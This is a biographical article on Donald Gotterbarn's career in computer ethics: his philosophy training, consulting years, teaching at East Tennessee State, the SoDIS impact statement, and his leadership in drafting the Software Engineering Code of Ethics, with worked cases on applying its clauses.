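# Donald Gotterbarn: Career, Codes of Ethics and Work for the ACM

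## From teaching philosophy to building software

Donald Gotterbarn is an American philosopher who became a software consultant and then a professor of computing. He is best known for his work on two codes of ethics for people who build computer systems. According to ACM's biography, *Donald Gotterbarn*, he chaired the committee that wrote the Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice in the 1990s, and later the committee that updated the ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct. He is now professor emeritus at East Tennessee State University (ETSU), where he arrived in 1990.

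The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is an international membership society for computing, founded in 1947. Its work includes publishing journals, recommending university curricula and maintaining a code of ethics for its members. A professional code sets out what the members of an occupation owe to clients, employers and the public. Members can consult it in a hard case or cite it when refusing an order, and the society can hold them to it. It is not law, and programmers who never join the society can ignore it. In *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics*, the philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum (2000) recounts that Donn Parker, who wrote about computer crime, proposed a code for the ACM and headed the committee to draft it, and that the ACM adopted a code in 1973.

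Around 1980 "computer ethics" was a new name for a small field. Walter Maner coined it in 1976, while teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia. He noticed that his cases often became harder, or changed character, when a computer was involved. He defined the field as the study of ethical problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology". The teaching kit he put together in 1978 covered privacy and confidentiality, computer crime, computer decisions, dependence on technology and professional codes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*. His colleague Deborah Johnson disagreed that computers created wholly new moral problems, and thought they gave old ones a new twist. The conduct of the people who write software was one topic among several in this early work, but it became Gotterbarn's main one.

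### A training in philosophy

Little in Gotterbarn's education pointed toward computing. He told Sarah Colson, who profiled him for a local newspaper in Johnson City, Tennessee, that he took a bachelor's degree at Hofstra University, a Master of Divinity at Colgate Rochester Divinity School, and then an MA and a PhD at the University of Rochester. The MA and PhD were both in philosophy, and he completed the PhD in 1971.

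Gotterbarn's early publications dealt with the philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. *Kant, Hume and Analyticity* (1974), a ten-page article in the journal *Kant-Studien*, is part of a long discussion of how Kant's division of judgments relates to Hume's. Kant called a judgment analytic if the concept of its subject already contains the predicate, and synthetic otherwise. His standard example of an analytic judgment is "All bodies are extended", since taking up space is part of what we mean by a body. Hume, a generation earlier, had separated relations of ideas, which we can know by thought alone, from matters of fact, which we have to learn from experience. The two divisions are similar, but they classify arithmetic differently. Hume counted 7 + 5 = 12 among the relations of ideas, while Kant thought it synthetic even though we need no experience to know it. Hume scholars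 still cite Gotterbarn's paper, including Peter Millican in a 2017 study of Hume's division and Ruth Weintraub in a 2022 article on Hume's nominalism.

In a discussion note signed from the University of Southern California (USC), Gotterbarn tested John Locke's claim that each of us knows by intuition that we exist against Locke's theory of ideas. In that theory, the mind makes some ideas itself, and these must match their originals because they are the originals. Other ideas are copies of something outside the mind, so we need a reason to think they are good copies. Locke's reason was that something outside the mind causes them, but our confidence in that causal connection depends on trusting the copies, so the argument is circular. Gotterbarn concluded that the theory could not support Locke's claim to self-knowledge, though he added that Locke's mistakes were less simplistic than people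 often said.

He later told Colson that a philosopher's job is to look at all sides of an argument, and admitted that this can make philosophers "a pain in the neck".

### The consulting years

Gotterbarn's interest in computers grew at USC, where he taught philosophy at the beginning of his career and sat in on computer classes in his spare time. In the mid-1970s he left philosophy teaching for computer consulting "with no academic training in computing", as he told the ACM's Special Interest Group on Computers and Society (SIGCAS) in the interview *Making A Difference Award (2003)*. He presumably meant that he had no degree in the subject, since he told Colson that he had taken computer classes as well as sat in on them.

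The East Tennessean, ETSU's student newspaper, gave a different chronology in 2003, reporting that he earned his doctorate in 1971 "while also working as a computer consultant". That would mean he began consulting several years earlier, in Rochester, before he taught at USC. His own account is more credible. He told Colson and SIGCAS much the same story, that he taught philosophy first and moved into computing later, and the 1974 paper fits it, since he was still publishing on Kant and Hume three years after his doctorate. He could also have done some paid computing work as a graduate student. But he describes being surprised at the importance of the projects people gave to someone with his background, which would be odd if he had already been consulting for years.

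A few years after his classes at USC, he moved to Pennsylvania and did computing work for the Philadelphia Navy Yard. He recalled working on systems for a cruiser, a destroyer and a submarine. According to the ACM's biography, he also worked on commercial, medical and financial systems, and developed and tested software for the United States and Saudi Arabian navies.

Accounts differ slightly on the two most sensitive items in the list, vote counting and missile defense. The East Tennessean includes them among the systems he developed, while the ACM describes his work on them as certification. Certifying a vote-counting program means checking whether software that somebody else wrote meets its requirements, and the certifier bears a different kind of blame from the programmer if the count goes wrong. The ACM's wording is more specific and probably closer to the truth. Neither source dates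 these contracts, so some of them may belong to the years after he went back to teaching.

Gotterbarn was bothered by how he and his colleagues judged their own work. They loved hard problems and took each successful project as a personal triumph. But success, he told ACM SIGCAS, meant "somehow getting a computer to do something that resembled what the customer wanted". Project after project, including his own, went ahead without anyone first considering how the product would affect people or how good the work was. He came to think that some attention to those effects at the start would have changed both how teams built systems and what the systems did once in use.

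He was also uneasy about who was building the software. He told Colson that computing "wasn't a formally-specified science" in those days, and pointed out that none of his own degrees was in computing or physics. He had a divinity degree and a doctorate in philosophy, yet he was working on warships. He concluded that the occupation needed standards.

Neither interview contains an example of harm from a system Gotterbarn worked on himself. He gave Colson the example of the supermarket scanner. His brother's first supermarket job required him to memorize the price of every item, which was slow but made him something of an ambassador to customers. With barcode scanners, cashiers came to see their job as scanning as many items per minute as possible. The scanner's designers, Gotterbarn said, "changed society in ways they had no idea they were doing". The story illustrates an effect that nobody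 put in the specification, but it is weaker evidence that the designers could have seen it coming, or that they should have built something else if they had. Gotterbarn was also recalling all of this decades later, after he had made a career of the subject. His recollections explain his change of direction well enough, but they aren't enough to establish how careless the software industry of the 1970s was as a whole.

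The book that put his worry into words was *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Weizenbaum had written a program, ELIZA, that gave a crude imitation of a psychotherapist in a first interview with a patient. The reaction appalled him. Some psychiatrists took the program as a sign that automated therapy was on its way, and students and staff at MIT confided in it. Bynum traces the book to Weizenbaum's concern at that response. (The International Society for Ethics and Information Technology later named an award for Weizenbaum, and Gotterbarn is among those who have received it.)

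The book taught Gotterbarn that products, and the way people develop them, embody values. He said he had talked about values as a philosopher without realizing this. He had started with the view that a program is a neutral tool and that any ethical question concerns what somebody later does with it. From Weizenbaum he took the view that developers settle part of the ethical question before the program ships, when they decide what to record, which errors to tolerate and whose convenience to put first. On this view, ethics is part of every programmer's ordinary work, even if they never work on anything as unusual as an automated therapist.

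He also remembered that philosophers seemed to be the only people addressing the problem in public, and mentioned a 1978 discussion by James Moor of whether there are decisions that computers should not make. His recollection can't be quite right, since Weizenbaum was a computer scientist and the ACM had adopted Parker's code several years before. Moor had also dealt with ethical problems in computing in practice. In his *Making A Difference Award (2003)* interview with ACM SIGCAS, he recalled writing logic programs for students at Dartmouth College in the early 1970s and realizing that he could watch and record what they did without their knowing. He asked the college to require a warning whenever a program saved information about its users, and the college agreed.

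Gotterbarn described his concerns at this time as "very pragmatic", because he was in the industry. He wanted standards and ways to make working professionals notice what their systems might do. He called this professional ethics, the standards that guide the decisions people make as members of an occupation.

### The first courses in computer ethics

Gotterbarn went back to teaching when someone in Pennsylvania offered him a job in computing. He told Colson that teaching had always been his "first love". He started a course in computer ethics and recalled discovering that only "three of us in the country" were teaching one in 1984.

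The figure is probably too low. Maner developed his course at Old Dominion in the second half of the 1970s and went on teaching it. Bynum attended one of Maner's workshops in 1978 and developed his own university course the next year. By the early 1980s Johnson was at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute with a grant to write teaching modules, which became her 1985 textbook *Computer Ethics*. If all three were teaching the subject in 1984, there were four teachers including Gotterbarn, not counting anyone who had adopted Maner's teaching kit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a publisher released the kit as a monograph in 1980 and sent it widely to colleges in America and elsewhere.

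Bynum wrote both the encyclopedia entry and the short history, so they are not independent evidence. He was also a participant, and neither work counts the courses running in any given year. But the ACM's 1978 model computer science curriculum offers some further support. It included an elective on the "Societal Aspects of Computing", as Keith Miller pointed out in an essay reprinted in *Teaching Computer Ethics*, edited by Bynum, Maner and Fodor. Miller, who later worked with Gotterbarn on the Software Engineering Code, thought the curriculum ambivalent about the subject, and the recommendation does not show that any department taught the elective. Still, it would be surprising if none had done so in six years.

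Perhaps Gotterbarn was counting only courses like his own. In an essay for the same volume, he said that computer science students need to study the ethical issues "which face the practicing computer professional", a narrower subject than the ethics of computer technology at large. He thought that the teacher of such a course had to know computing in detail but did not need to be a trained philosopher. Such courses stayed rare for some time. According to the annotated *Bibliography (Computers, Information and Ethics)*, only two of the eleven syllabi in a collection that Batya Friedman and Terry Winograd edited in 1990 focused on ethics for computer professionals. On a narrow count, then, three in 1984 is believable. But Maner had also designed his course mainly for computer science students, so even this reading is generous. The safest conclusion is that Gotterbarn knew of very few colleagues.

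He also told Colson that nobody was teaching computer ethics when he first saw the need for standards, and that the term "hadn't really been" invented. That could be true of his first year or so as a consultant, but not of 1984, when Maner's name for the field had been in use for years.

The years between that first course and his move to Tennessee are the hardest part of his career to trace. Colson places the job in Pennsylvania but does not name the college. Neither the ACM's biography nor East Tennessee State University's *Gotterbarn receives ACM award* (2018) covers the period. By the end of it, he had found more colleagues. In February 1990 a newsletter for computer science teachers listed him on a panel with Johnson, Miller and the computer security researcher Gene Spafford, under the title *Methods of integrating the study of ethics into the computer science curriculum* (1990).

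## Teaching software engineering and its ethics at East Tennessee State University

Gotterbarn moved to East Tennessee State University in 1990 to help set up a master's program in software engineering. Software engineering covers the whole job of producing software, from finding out what a client needs to testing and maintaining the result. ACM's biography credits him with developing the program, while the university says he helped establish it. The university's account is probably safer to rely on, since one person rarely creates a new degree alone.

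A few years later he founded the Software Engineering Ethics Research Institute (SEERI), in 1996 according to the university and in 1997 according to Colson. The university should know its own institute's history, but it was writing in 2018, and the earlier date could refer to the first plans and the later one to the opening. The university calls SEERI a "virtual research institute", which suggests a network of collaborators more than a building with staff. Colson reports that Gotterbarn retired in 2005. East Tennessee State University's *Donald Gotterbarn, PhD* lists him as faculty emeritus, and in 2018 the university still described him as SEERI's director.

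He also held visiting posts, which the ACM's biography lists without dates. He was a visiting scientist at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh, and a research fellow at the Australian National University and at Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne. He was a visiting professor at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand and at the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility in Leicester, England. The Pittsburgh post may date from the early 1990s, since the institute distributed a videotape of his on professionalism and ethics in 1991.

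### What a computer ethics course should teach

Two years after he arrived, Gotterbarn published the article *The Use and Abuse of Computer Ethics* (1992), which John Weckert reprinted in his anthology *Computer Ethics* (2007). Gotterbarn wanted courses to deal with the decisions professionals make while building systems, and he thought the young field was developing two bad habits instead.

Some teachers used the name "pop ethics" for a course made up of news stories about viruses, computer-aided bank robbery and harmful malfunctions. Its defenders argued that students need to learn that computers can threaten human values. Gotterbarn answered that anyone who reads a newspaper or watches television already knows this. He was more worried that a student who programs the library's computer part-time would hear about a failed safety switch at a nuclear reactor and decide that ethics is somebody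 else's problem. He also thought that a student who tries to do the right thing doesn't learn much from a case about a fraudster.

He particularly disliked a classroom dilemma in which a programmer's mother has a painful, fatal disease and the programmer can pay for her medicine only by committing computer fraud. Gotterbarn said this was no more a problem in computer ethics than beating someone to death with a law book is a problem in legal ethics. The dilemma also has no good answer, and repeatedly studying such cases teaches students that ethical problems never have one. He feared that students would then give in when an employer asked them to do something wrong, because they expected nobody to support them.

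Gotterbarn cited Leventhal, Instone and Chilson's study of computer scientists' responses as evidence that people in computing do agree about many cases. He complained that Donn Parker kept only the most divisive scenarios for a new edition of his collection, although the early one had produced substantial agreement on several cases. But Parker's judges included lawyers and philosophers as well as computer managers. If computer scientists agree more than a mixed group does, that may be because they have found the right answer or just because they share the same training and its blind spots.

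The other habit Gotterbarn criticized was insisting that a philosopher or theologian teach the course, an unusual complaint from someone with degrees in both subjects. He argued that the main moral theories disagree mostly about why an act is wrong, and much less often about whether it is. A developer can test software properly out of duty or for the sake of the results, and the users are equally safe. He thought a few hours' reading on the theories was enough, and quoted a remark comparing their use in moral life to the use of fluid mechanics in milking a cow. The argument works well for careful testing but less well where duties and results conflict, for instance if a system could save lives by using medical records that patients had never agreed to share.

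He wanted cases with enough technical detail for students to work out a solution. In one, developers are building a system to record how long ambulances take to reach an accident and then a hospital, so that planners can redraw the ambulance districts. While testing a prototype, the developers find many trips with no recorded time. The paramedics were too busy with critically ill patients to write it down, so the data lack the trips that matter most. If the developers drop the blanks, the averages will look fine and the new districts may fail the sickest patients. The students have to find the flaw, compare the technical options and foresee how each would affect patients.

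In another case, a library wants to know which books are popular enough to need extra copies. It only needs a count for each book, but a programmer could store each borrower's name next to the title without noticing that this small decision about the database affects privacy. Storing the names would expose what people read and might make them afraid to read what they like.

Gotterbarn wanted teachers to use such cases several times in every technical course, and a large final-year project to bring the professional issues together. He said that research on business ethics courses at the University of Delaware had "proven" this method the most effective, though business ethics is a different subject. He also cited work by James Rest, which found that case discussions go best when professors and students talk as peers. He concluded that it was better if the professor was not an ethics specialist,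 but that doesn't follow, because a specialist can also treat students as peers.

### Whether the subject is wider than professional conduct

Gotterbarn assumed that most people want to do the right thing, even when they build harmful systems. He told ACM SIGCAS that the developers of a new technology become fascinated with the challenge of making it work and see the harm only later, when they have to rework it. Sometimes they then overreact, he said, as on the early web, where alarm about pornography led to restrictions on naked pictures that also applied to the Venus de Milo and medical photographs of breast cancer. He similarly told Colson that people can be too excited by an invention to think about their responsibilities.

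His story about supermarket scanners, whose designers changed the cashier's job without meaning to, fits this account but fits less well with his narrow idea of the course. A designer could follow every accepted standard of software engineering and still change the job the same way. Deciding whether that matters, and who should have a say, requires asking what sort of work and shops are worth having.

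In *What is Computer Ethics?* (1985), James Moor defined computer ethics as the study of the nature and social impact of computer technology, along with how to form and justify policies for its ethical use. Computers let people do things that no rule yet covers, and Moor thought someone had to work out what the rules should be. On this view, the field includes both the conduct of programmers and what a government, a shop or a parent should do with a computer that works perfectly.

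Deborah Johnson's "new twist" position is easier to reconcile with Gotterbarn's. Luciano Floridi, in an essay in Weckert's anthology, reports her view that traditional moral principles are enough, and Gotterbarn also saw no need for a new theory. Floridi did see a need for one. He thought the focus on cases and decisions was partly why most philosophers looked down on computer ethics as a merely practical subject, on a level with an ethics of carpentry. Gotterbarn probably would not have minded the comparison, since he wanted ethics to be part of the craft.

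Walter Maner, who had named the field of computer ethics, wrote in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* that he was "greatly disturbed" when courses became a tool for indoctrinating students in proper professional conduct. He gave Gotterbarn as an example, for treating the "socialization" of students as one of the field's goals. A course that mainly passes on an occupation's standards is a poor place to learn that those standards are wrong. Gotterbarn himself had come to reject his colleagues' standards while he was a consultant.

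Gotterbarn could reply that he meant to teach better standards than the ones he had met in industry. But students would still need a way to judge which standards are better, and the theory he had cut to a few hours' reading could help provide one. He seems to have moved some way toward his critics' position. In the ACM SIGCAS interview, he called for a better understanding of how philosophical theories apply in the real world and recommended a paper by Moor on the subject. On the argument over scope, Weckert judged that the professional approach never became the focus of computer ethics, though it remained an important part of the field.

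### The tenth strand

Despite their disagreement, Johnson, Maner and Gotterbarn all sat on the 25-member steering committee of Project ImpactCS, which C. Dianne Martin of George Washington University chaired. In January 1996 the committee issued its second report, *Implementing the Tenth Strand*, with Martin, Chuck Huff, Gotterbarn and Keith Miller as its primary authors. *Communications of the ACM*, the society's magazine, published it that December as *Implementing a Tenth Strand in the CS Curriculum*.

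The four wanted ethics and social impact to become a required area of study in computer science, a tenth strand alongside the nine technical areas of the existing model curriculum. In 1978 the ACM had recommended only an elective, which a department could leave out and a student could avoid. The Project ImpactCS report set out the units of knowledge that the new area should contain, ways for departments to introduce them, classroom techniques for teaching the basic skills, and sources of teaching material.

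The proposal suited Gotterbarn's views better than a single ethics course would have, because a required area sets what students must cover but still allows a department to spread it over several courses. It also accommodated both sides of the argument about scope, since its title included social impact as well as ethics.

The idea largely succeeded. The curriculum guidelines that the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society published in 2001 included a required area called Social and Professional Issues, though the report was probably one influence among several. The guidelines don't bind universities, and a department could still meet the requirement with a few lectures at the end of a course, which Gotterbarn had warned against.

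### The Software Development Impact Statement

Courses could reach only future developers, so Gotterbarn and Simon Rogerson of De Montfort University in Leicester developed a procedure for people already at work. Rogerson had started as a programmer in 1972 and worked in industry for about a decade before becoming a lecturer. In his interview for ACM SIGCAS's *Making A Difference Award (2005)*, he recalled seeing few projects succeed in those years and many fail. By the early 1990s he had decided that developers looked at their projects too narrowly, and he found computer ethics through Johnson's writings. In 1995 he launched the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility, where Gotterbarn was later a visiting professor.

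Their procedure, the Software Development Impact Statement (SoDIS), adapts the environmental impact statement used for construction projects. In *Reducing Software Failures*, Gotterbarn argued that a system can be on time, within budget and meet every requirement, and still fail. His example was the Aegis radar system on the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard (the paper gives 263). He considered the system's user interface a primary factor, because its designers had not thought enough about sailors reading it in a hostile environment.

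Other methods already asked developers to look for risks and consult stakeholders. Barry Boehm's "Win-Win" model, for instance, had them find out what each stakeholder would count as a win and then negotiate a plan that satisfied everyone. Gotterbarn thought it came close, but it defined a stakeholder as someone with a direct business interest in the product, which excluded the airline passengers. It also left every requirement open to negotiation, with no way to mark one as morally compulsory or forbidden.

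SoDIS defines a stakeholder as anyone the project may affect, whether or not they use the system or pay for it. The analyst lists the project's tasks and stakeholders, then answers a fixed set of 32 questions for each pairing of task and stakeholder, such as whether the task might cause the stakeholder to lose information or property, discriminate against them, or ignore their needs. Gotterbarn built the questions from several computing codes and from the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, which include "Don't kill", "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promises". Whenever the answer is yes, the analyst records the concern, rates its importance and proposes a remedy. The team can then change the task, drop it or add a new one.

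Suppose the ambulance project has 20 tasks and five stakeholders: patients, paramedics, ambulance services, hospitals and the county that is paying. This gives 100 pairs of a task and a stakeholder. One pair is "calculate average journey times" and the patients. When considering the question about ignored needs, the analyst should ask whose journeys are in the average, and a good analyst would add a task to recover the missing times from hospital records. An ordinary project plan would not include this task, because the calculation itself contains no error.

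Gotterbarn called the process a "major clerical task". With 32 questions for each pair, 100 pairs require up to 3,200 questions, which would take nearly nine hours at ten seconds each. Including an overlooked sixth stakeholder, the residents who might end up farther from an ambulance station, would add 20 pairs and up to 640 questions. The true totals are lower because some questions concern a developer's general duties rather than a particular stakeholder.

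Gotterbarn and Rogerson therefore produced a program, the SoDIS Project Auditor, with partial funding from the US National Science Foundation. It suggests stakeholders for each type of project, records every answer and lets the analyst answer "no" for all stakeholders at once. The last feature saves a lot of time but makes it easy for a tired analyst to skip the thinking the procedure is meant to prompt.

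An analyst using the program also still has to foresee the problems. In Gotterbarn's ambulance case, the developers discovered the blank records only when they tried out a prototype, so an analyst working from the plan alone could have missed the crucial pair. Weckert argued that assessment has to continue as a technology develops, because judging it before it exists depends on predictions, which are often wrong, and waiting until it is in use may allow avoidable harm. SoDIS partly allows for this, with separate reviews when a team first considers a project, when it sets the requirements and when it has a detailed plan.

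The evidence that SoDIS works comes mostly from the people who developed it. Gotterbarn reported that tests in Britain and the United States had helped to identify risks early, but he didn't say how many projects were involved or compare them with teams that worked without SoDIS. In *Responsible Risk Assessment with Software Development*, Gotterbarn and Rogerson (2005) said that developers had applied the process effectively in different fields on several continents, and that its successes were strong evidence that narrow objectives are a root cause of failed projects. Successes alone can't establish that, because a team willing to answer hundreds of questions about its stakeholders is probably already more careful than most. It would have to be compared with equally careful teams that used another method.

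Much of the later work took place in New Zealand. *SoDIS SEPIA*, by Clear, McHaney and Gotterbarn, describes a collaborative research program on the procedure, which began small in 2001 and gathered momentum. In *Using SoDIS as a Risk Analysis Process*, Gotterbarn and Clear (2004) proposed the procedure as a teaching aid for courses in software engineering, project management and ethics, and illustrated it with brief case studies. It suits the classroom because students have small projects, which keep the number of pairs manageable, and because they learn from the exercise even if the plan never changes.

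The most interesting criticism of SoDIS also came from New Zealand, and Gotterbarn helped write it. *Developing Software in Bicultural Context* (Gotterbarn, Clear and colleagues, 2006) reviewed a SoDIS analysis of software for Māori culture. It found tensions between a Māori worldview and the values built into the procedure, and discussed how to avoid a kind of colonization when working across two cultures. Gotterbarn had learned from Weizenbaum that products embody the values of the people who make them, and this was true of SoDIS as well. An analyst can add questions to the standard 32, but has to know which ones are missing. For a project like this one, that means involving Māori stakeholders in choosing the questions as well as in answering them.

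### European research

After he retired, Gotterbarn took part in research for the European Union. The ACM's biography mentions funded projects on visual analytics, which uses interactive displays to help people find patterns in large amounts of data, and on responsible research and innovation, which tries to address ethical and social concerns while research is under way. Colson describes several projects to help the EU understand its police systems and make ethical decisions about them, at a time when police forces were increasingly analyzing data across borders. Neither source names the projects or gives his formal position, and the police work may overlap with the visual analytics project. He told Colson that he traveled to Europe several times a year and could make suggestions if he thought something was going in the wrong direction. This sounds like the role of an ethics adviser with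 no power to stop a project.

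## Writing the Software Engineering Code with Keith Miller and Simon Rogerson

In 1993, two large computing societies took up the lack of standards that had worried Gotterbarn as a consultant. In May, the IEEE Computer Society set up a steering committee to plan how software engineering could become a profession. The ACM endorsed its own commission, and by January 1994 the societies had formed a joint committee. Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson (1997) write in *Software Engineering Code of Ethics* that the committee wanted standard definitions, a required body of knowledge, ethical standards and university curricula. Gotterbarn chaired the task force on ethics.

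The ACM already had a code, which Gotterbarn had helped revise in 1992, but it bound only ACM members and covered every kind of computing work. In *How the New Software Engineering Code of Ethics Affects You*, Gotterbarn (1999) argued that software engineers needed their own code because they have obligations to people at three levels: honesty and fairness as human beings, extra care as professionals, and specific duties, such as adequate testing, as software engineers. A code that covers only honesty and fairness can't help much with a decision about testing.

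Keith Miller and Simon Rogerson made up the executive committee with Gotterbarn. Miller, who had worked with Gotterbarn on the Project ImpactCS report, was a computer scientist who researched software testing, computer science education and ethics. By 2009, when he and Gotterbarn published *The Public Is the Priority*, Miller held a named professorship at the University of Illinois at Springfield. The three men signed the published drafts and announcements together and did not say who wrote which part, so Gotterbarn can be credited with leading the work, but not with writing the code alone.

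### A task force of volunteers

Apart from the authors, the main source on the drafting is Michael Davis, a philosopher at the Illinois Institute of Technology. Observers from his research center, the Center for the Study of Ethics in the Professions (CSEP), followed the project from the beginning. In 2007 the center put an archive of the email discussion online. Davis then wrote a history of the project from his own experience and interviews with key participants. The center released it in January 2009, according to CSEP's *Code Making* (2009), though Davis's *Vita* (2019) gives the title as *Code Writing*. Davis was also a member of the task force, so he is more a critical insider than an independent historian.

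Davis drew practical lessons from the project in *Eighteen rules for writing a code of professional ethics* (2007). He reports that a worldwide call for volunteers brought in fewer than 60 names. The finished code lists 25 people, including the executive committee. When Davis asked about the list, Gotterbarn admitted that at least two of them "never contributed anything". He had felt unable to remove a volunteer, so he had written to ask how people wanted their names to appear, apparently hoping that some would withdraw, but they replied with their preferred spellings. Davis thought it "pettifogging" to distinguish members from participating members, and concluded that a code shouldn't list names.

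The task force started by dividing the work among groups with separate topics. Davis found almost no overlap between those topics and the eight principles of the final code, and he advises other drafters to collect provisions before deciding on a structure. Gotterbarn's team studied the codes of the ACM, the IEEE, the British Computer Society, the National Society of Professional Engineers and several other bodies. The organizers had planned to do as much as possible by email, but much of the work happened in ordinary meetings of two to six people. The software engineers Davis interviewed considered conference calls second best.

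### From the first draft to approval

The first draft went to the joint steering committee in December 1996, according to Gotterbarn's chronology. Davis thought it a mistake to show early drafts to people in authority, because they form opinions they later find hard to take back. He says the task force made this mistake and that it nearly caused the code to be rejected and the task force to end. Gotterbarn's published account doesn't mention any such crisis.

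The second draft circulated in early 1997. The third appeared that November in the two societies' magazines, *Computer* and *Communications of the ACM*, with a ballot for readers. Just over 60 people returned it, though Davis estimated the combined subscriptions at perhaps a hundred thousand. Readers had little time to respond, since the fourth draft, which took account of the ballots, went to the steering committee in December.

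The fifth draft went through the IEEE's procedure for approving technical standards. Reviewers from each group with a stake in the result vote on a draft and give reasons for any objection. The drafters must answer each objection or change the text, and an objector whose suggestion they accept counts as a supporter. The draft received just under 150 votes. The chair of the steering committee had recommended the procedure at the start, but the task force had improvised instead, and Davis thought the process it ended up with was even more complicated.

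This is his most serious criticism of how Gotterbarn's group worked, and Gotterbarn seems to have come to largely agree with it. In an essay for Davis's *Writing a Code of Ethics* (1999), he praised the formal reviews for bringing in useful comments and preventing last-minute changes. He had learned the danger of such changes in 1992, when he and two colleagues presented the ACM's revised code to its council in the morning and left before the afternoon vote. The council made significant amendments that he believed the three of them could have prevented.

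The draft passed its IEEE review in September 1998 and became version 5.2 after a legal check. Davis dates the ACM's approval to October 19, 1998, while Gotterbarn's chronology puts it in November and the IEEE Computer Society's in December. Davis's date is probably more reliable, since he gives an exact day and worked from the archive. Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson reported in *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the leaders of both societies approved the code unanimously. Elsewhere Gotterbarn gave 1999 as the year of adoption, perhaps thinking of the publication and copyright date. The IEEE Computer Society called the code "recently approved" in a 2016 press release, apparently because it reused the old announcement.

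Gotterbarn said that people from every continent had taken part and that the code represented a movement toward international consensus. The number of participants was small for such a broad claim. When the National Association for the Education of Young Children, with over 100,000 members, wrote its code in the 1980s, more than 800 teachers answered the first questionnaire. But Davis thought a few hundred participants was as many as most drafters could hope for. He also found the votes useful for checking the claims of prominent software engineers, who had predicted wide opposition to provisions that members then approved by as much as 20 to 1.

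### Principles, rules and the public interest

The final code has eight principles, on the public, client and employer, product, judgment, management, profession, colleagues and self. The principles contain 80 numbered clauses, which the authors describe as illustrations rather than a complete list. The short version gives only the principles and a brief preamble.

The code's short and full versions were a compromise between two groups of reviewers. One group, which Gotterbarn associated with virtue ethics, trusted a professional's character and wanted an inspiring text with little detail. The other wanted exact rights and duties, and one reviewer asked the authors to state how many tests count as adequate. Gotterbarn found that any rule acceptable to one group was unacceptable to the other. The short version met the demand for brevity and the full version supplied the detail, though the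 authors warned readers not to use the short version alone.

They refused to name technical methods in the code. One proposal would have required engineers to test every path through any program above a certain level of complexity. Gotterbarn objected that techniques improve constantly, while revising the code takes at least a year. Approving some methods and leaving out others might also discourage people from developing better ones. Under Clause 3.06, engineers should therefore follow the most appropriate professional standards available and depart from them only for ethical or technical reasons.

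The most important revision put the public first. In the 1997 draft, the first principle covered the product, which was to be useful, on time, reasonably priced and "free of error", and the second covered the public. The authors reversed these to match the order in which engineers should consider their obligations, and wrote in the preamble that the public's health, safety and welfare are "primary" in every judgment. Under the principle on clients and employers, engineers should serve the best interests of both, but only in ways "consistent with the public interest".

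The 1997 draft already gave the public priority. Under one of its clauses, engineers were not to put an employer's interest ahead of the public's. Under the corresponding clause in the final text, they need only "moderate" the various interests with the public good. The final preamble states the rule more prominently, so an engineer who wants to cite it to a manager would do better to quote the preamble than the clause.

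Other changes also loosened some provisions and tightened others. Davis recalls that members removed many of the high-minded provisions from the early drafts. For example, the 1997 draft told engineers to donate their skills to good causes, while the final code says they should "be encouraged to volunteer" them. But Gotterbarn found that reviewers often wanted stricter rules about the work itself. Most of them wanted to strike the word "significant" from a duty to report significant errors, so that nobody could avoid reporting errors by calling them insignificant. Reviewers seem to have been more willing to accept strict duties in their work than to let a professional society tell them how to be good citizens.

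### Two cases

Gotterbarn and Miller tested the order of priorities on an invented case. An engineer was the lead programmer for a radar that lets soldiers and police see people through walls. The engineer's company now wants a secret device that makes the radar show its targets several meters from where they are, so it can sell the radar to one side and the device to the other. The engineer owes the company loyalty under Principle 2 and has to keep its secrets under clause 2.05. But clause 1.04 requires engineers to disclose dangers to the public, and a misled soldier could shoot the wrong person.

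Gotterbarn and Miller settle the conflict in favor of the public, but they say the engineer should start inside the company. Under clause 6.12, engineers should raise serious violations with the people involved. Under clause 6.13, they should report the violations to the appropriate authorities when talking to those people is clearly impossible, counterproductive or dangerous. The engineer could talk to managers, get a second opinion from a lawyer or ethics adviser, and then approach the executives. If the company still insists on endangering people, the engineer has to act against its wishes. Gotterbarn and Miller admit that the personal consequences could be catastrophic. They also make the case look simpler than it is, because they count the people whom the radar targets as part of the public, and the secret device might well protect those people.

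In the encyclopedia article *Software Engineering Ethics*, Gotterbarn posed a harder case. It is the day before an election, and an engineer's program for counting internet votes has not had enough testing. The client wants to meet the deadline. Releasing the program risks a wrong count, but withholding it would stop people from voting. Gotterbarn did not go through the clauses, but several of them clearly apply:

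| Clause | What it means for the engineer |
|---|---|
| 1.03 | Don't approve the program without good reason to believe that it is safe and passes appropriate tests |
| 1.04 | Tell the appropriate authorities about the danger |
| 1.06 | Don't let anyone believe that the testing is complete |
| 2.06 | Tell the client promptly that the project is in trouble |
| 3.10 | Ensure adequate testing |

These clauses rule out shipping the program quietly to please the client, and under clause 2.06 the engineer should have warned the client as soon as the testing fell behind. If the client won't tell the election officials, the engineer should, because the duty of confidentiality applies only where it is consistent with the public interest.

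But putting the public first doesn't settle whether to release the program, because either choice could harm the public. The preamble offers questions for such cases, including how a reasonably well-informed public would view the decision and how it would affect the least powerful people. Gotterbarn added that the quality and coverage of the completed tests matter. If the engineer has tested the counting thoroughly and only the display of results is left to test, an open release with extra checks might be defensible. If the counting is untested, the officials need another way to take votes, such as paper ballots. The engineer still has to judge which situation applies. The authors accepted this and wrote in the preamble that the code is not an "ethical algorithm".

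### Objections

Some critics thought the code too long. The Engineering Ethics Blog (2009) contrasted the full version, at over 2,400 words, with the IEEE's own code of 256. The authors answered that the details make the principles usable. Davis doubted that anyone knew which length works better, since he had found little beyond anecdote and personal preference on either side.

Other reviewers thought the clauses were too demanding for people without power. Under clause 3.05 engineers must ensure an appropriate method for any project they work on, and some objected that only a project manager could promise this. Gotterbarn's general answer was that engineers can appeal to the code when someone presses them to act badly. Under the principle on management, managers must not ask for anything inconsistent with the code or punish anyone for raising an ethical concern, but this helps engineers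 only if their manager accepts the code too.

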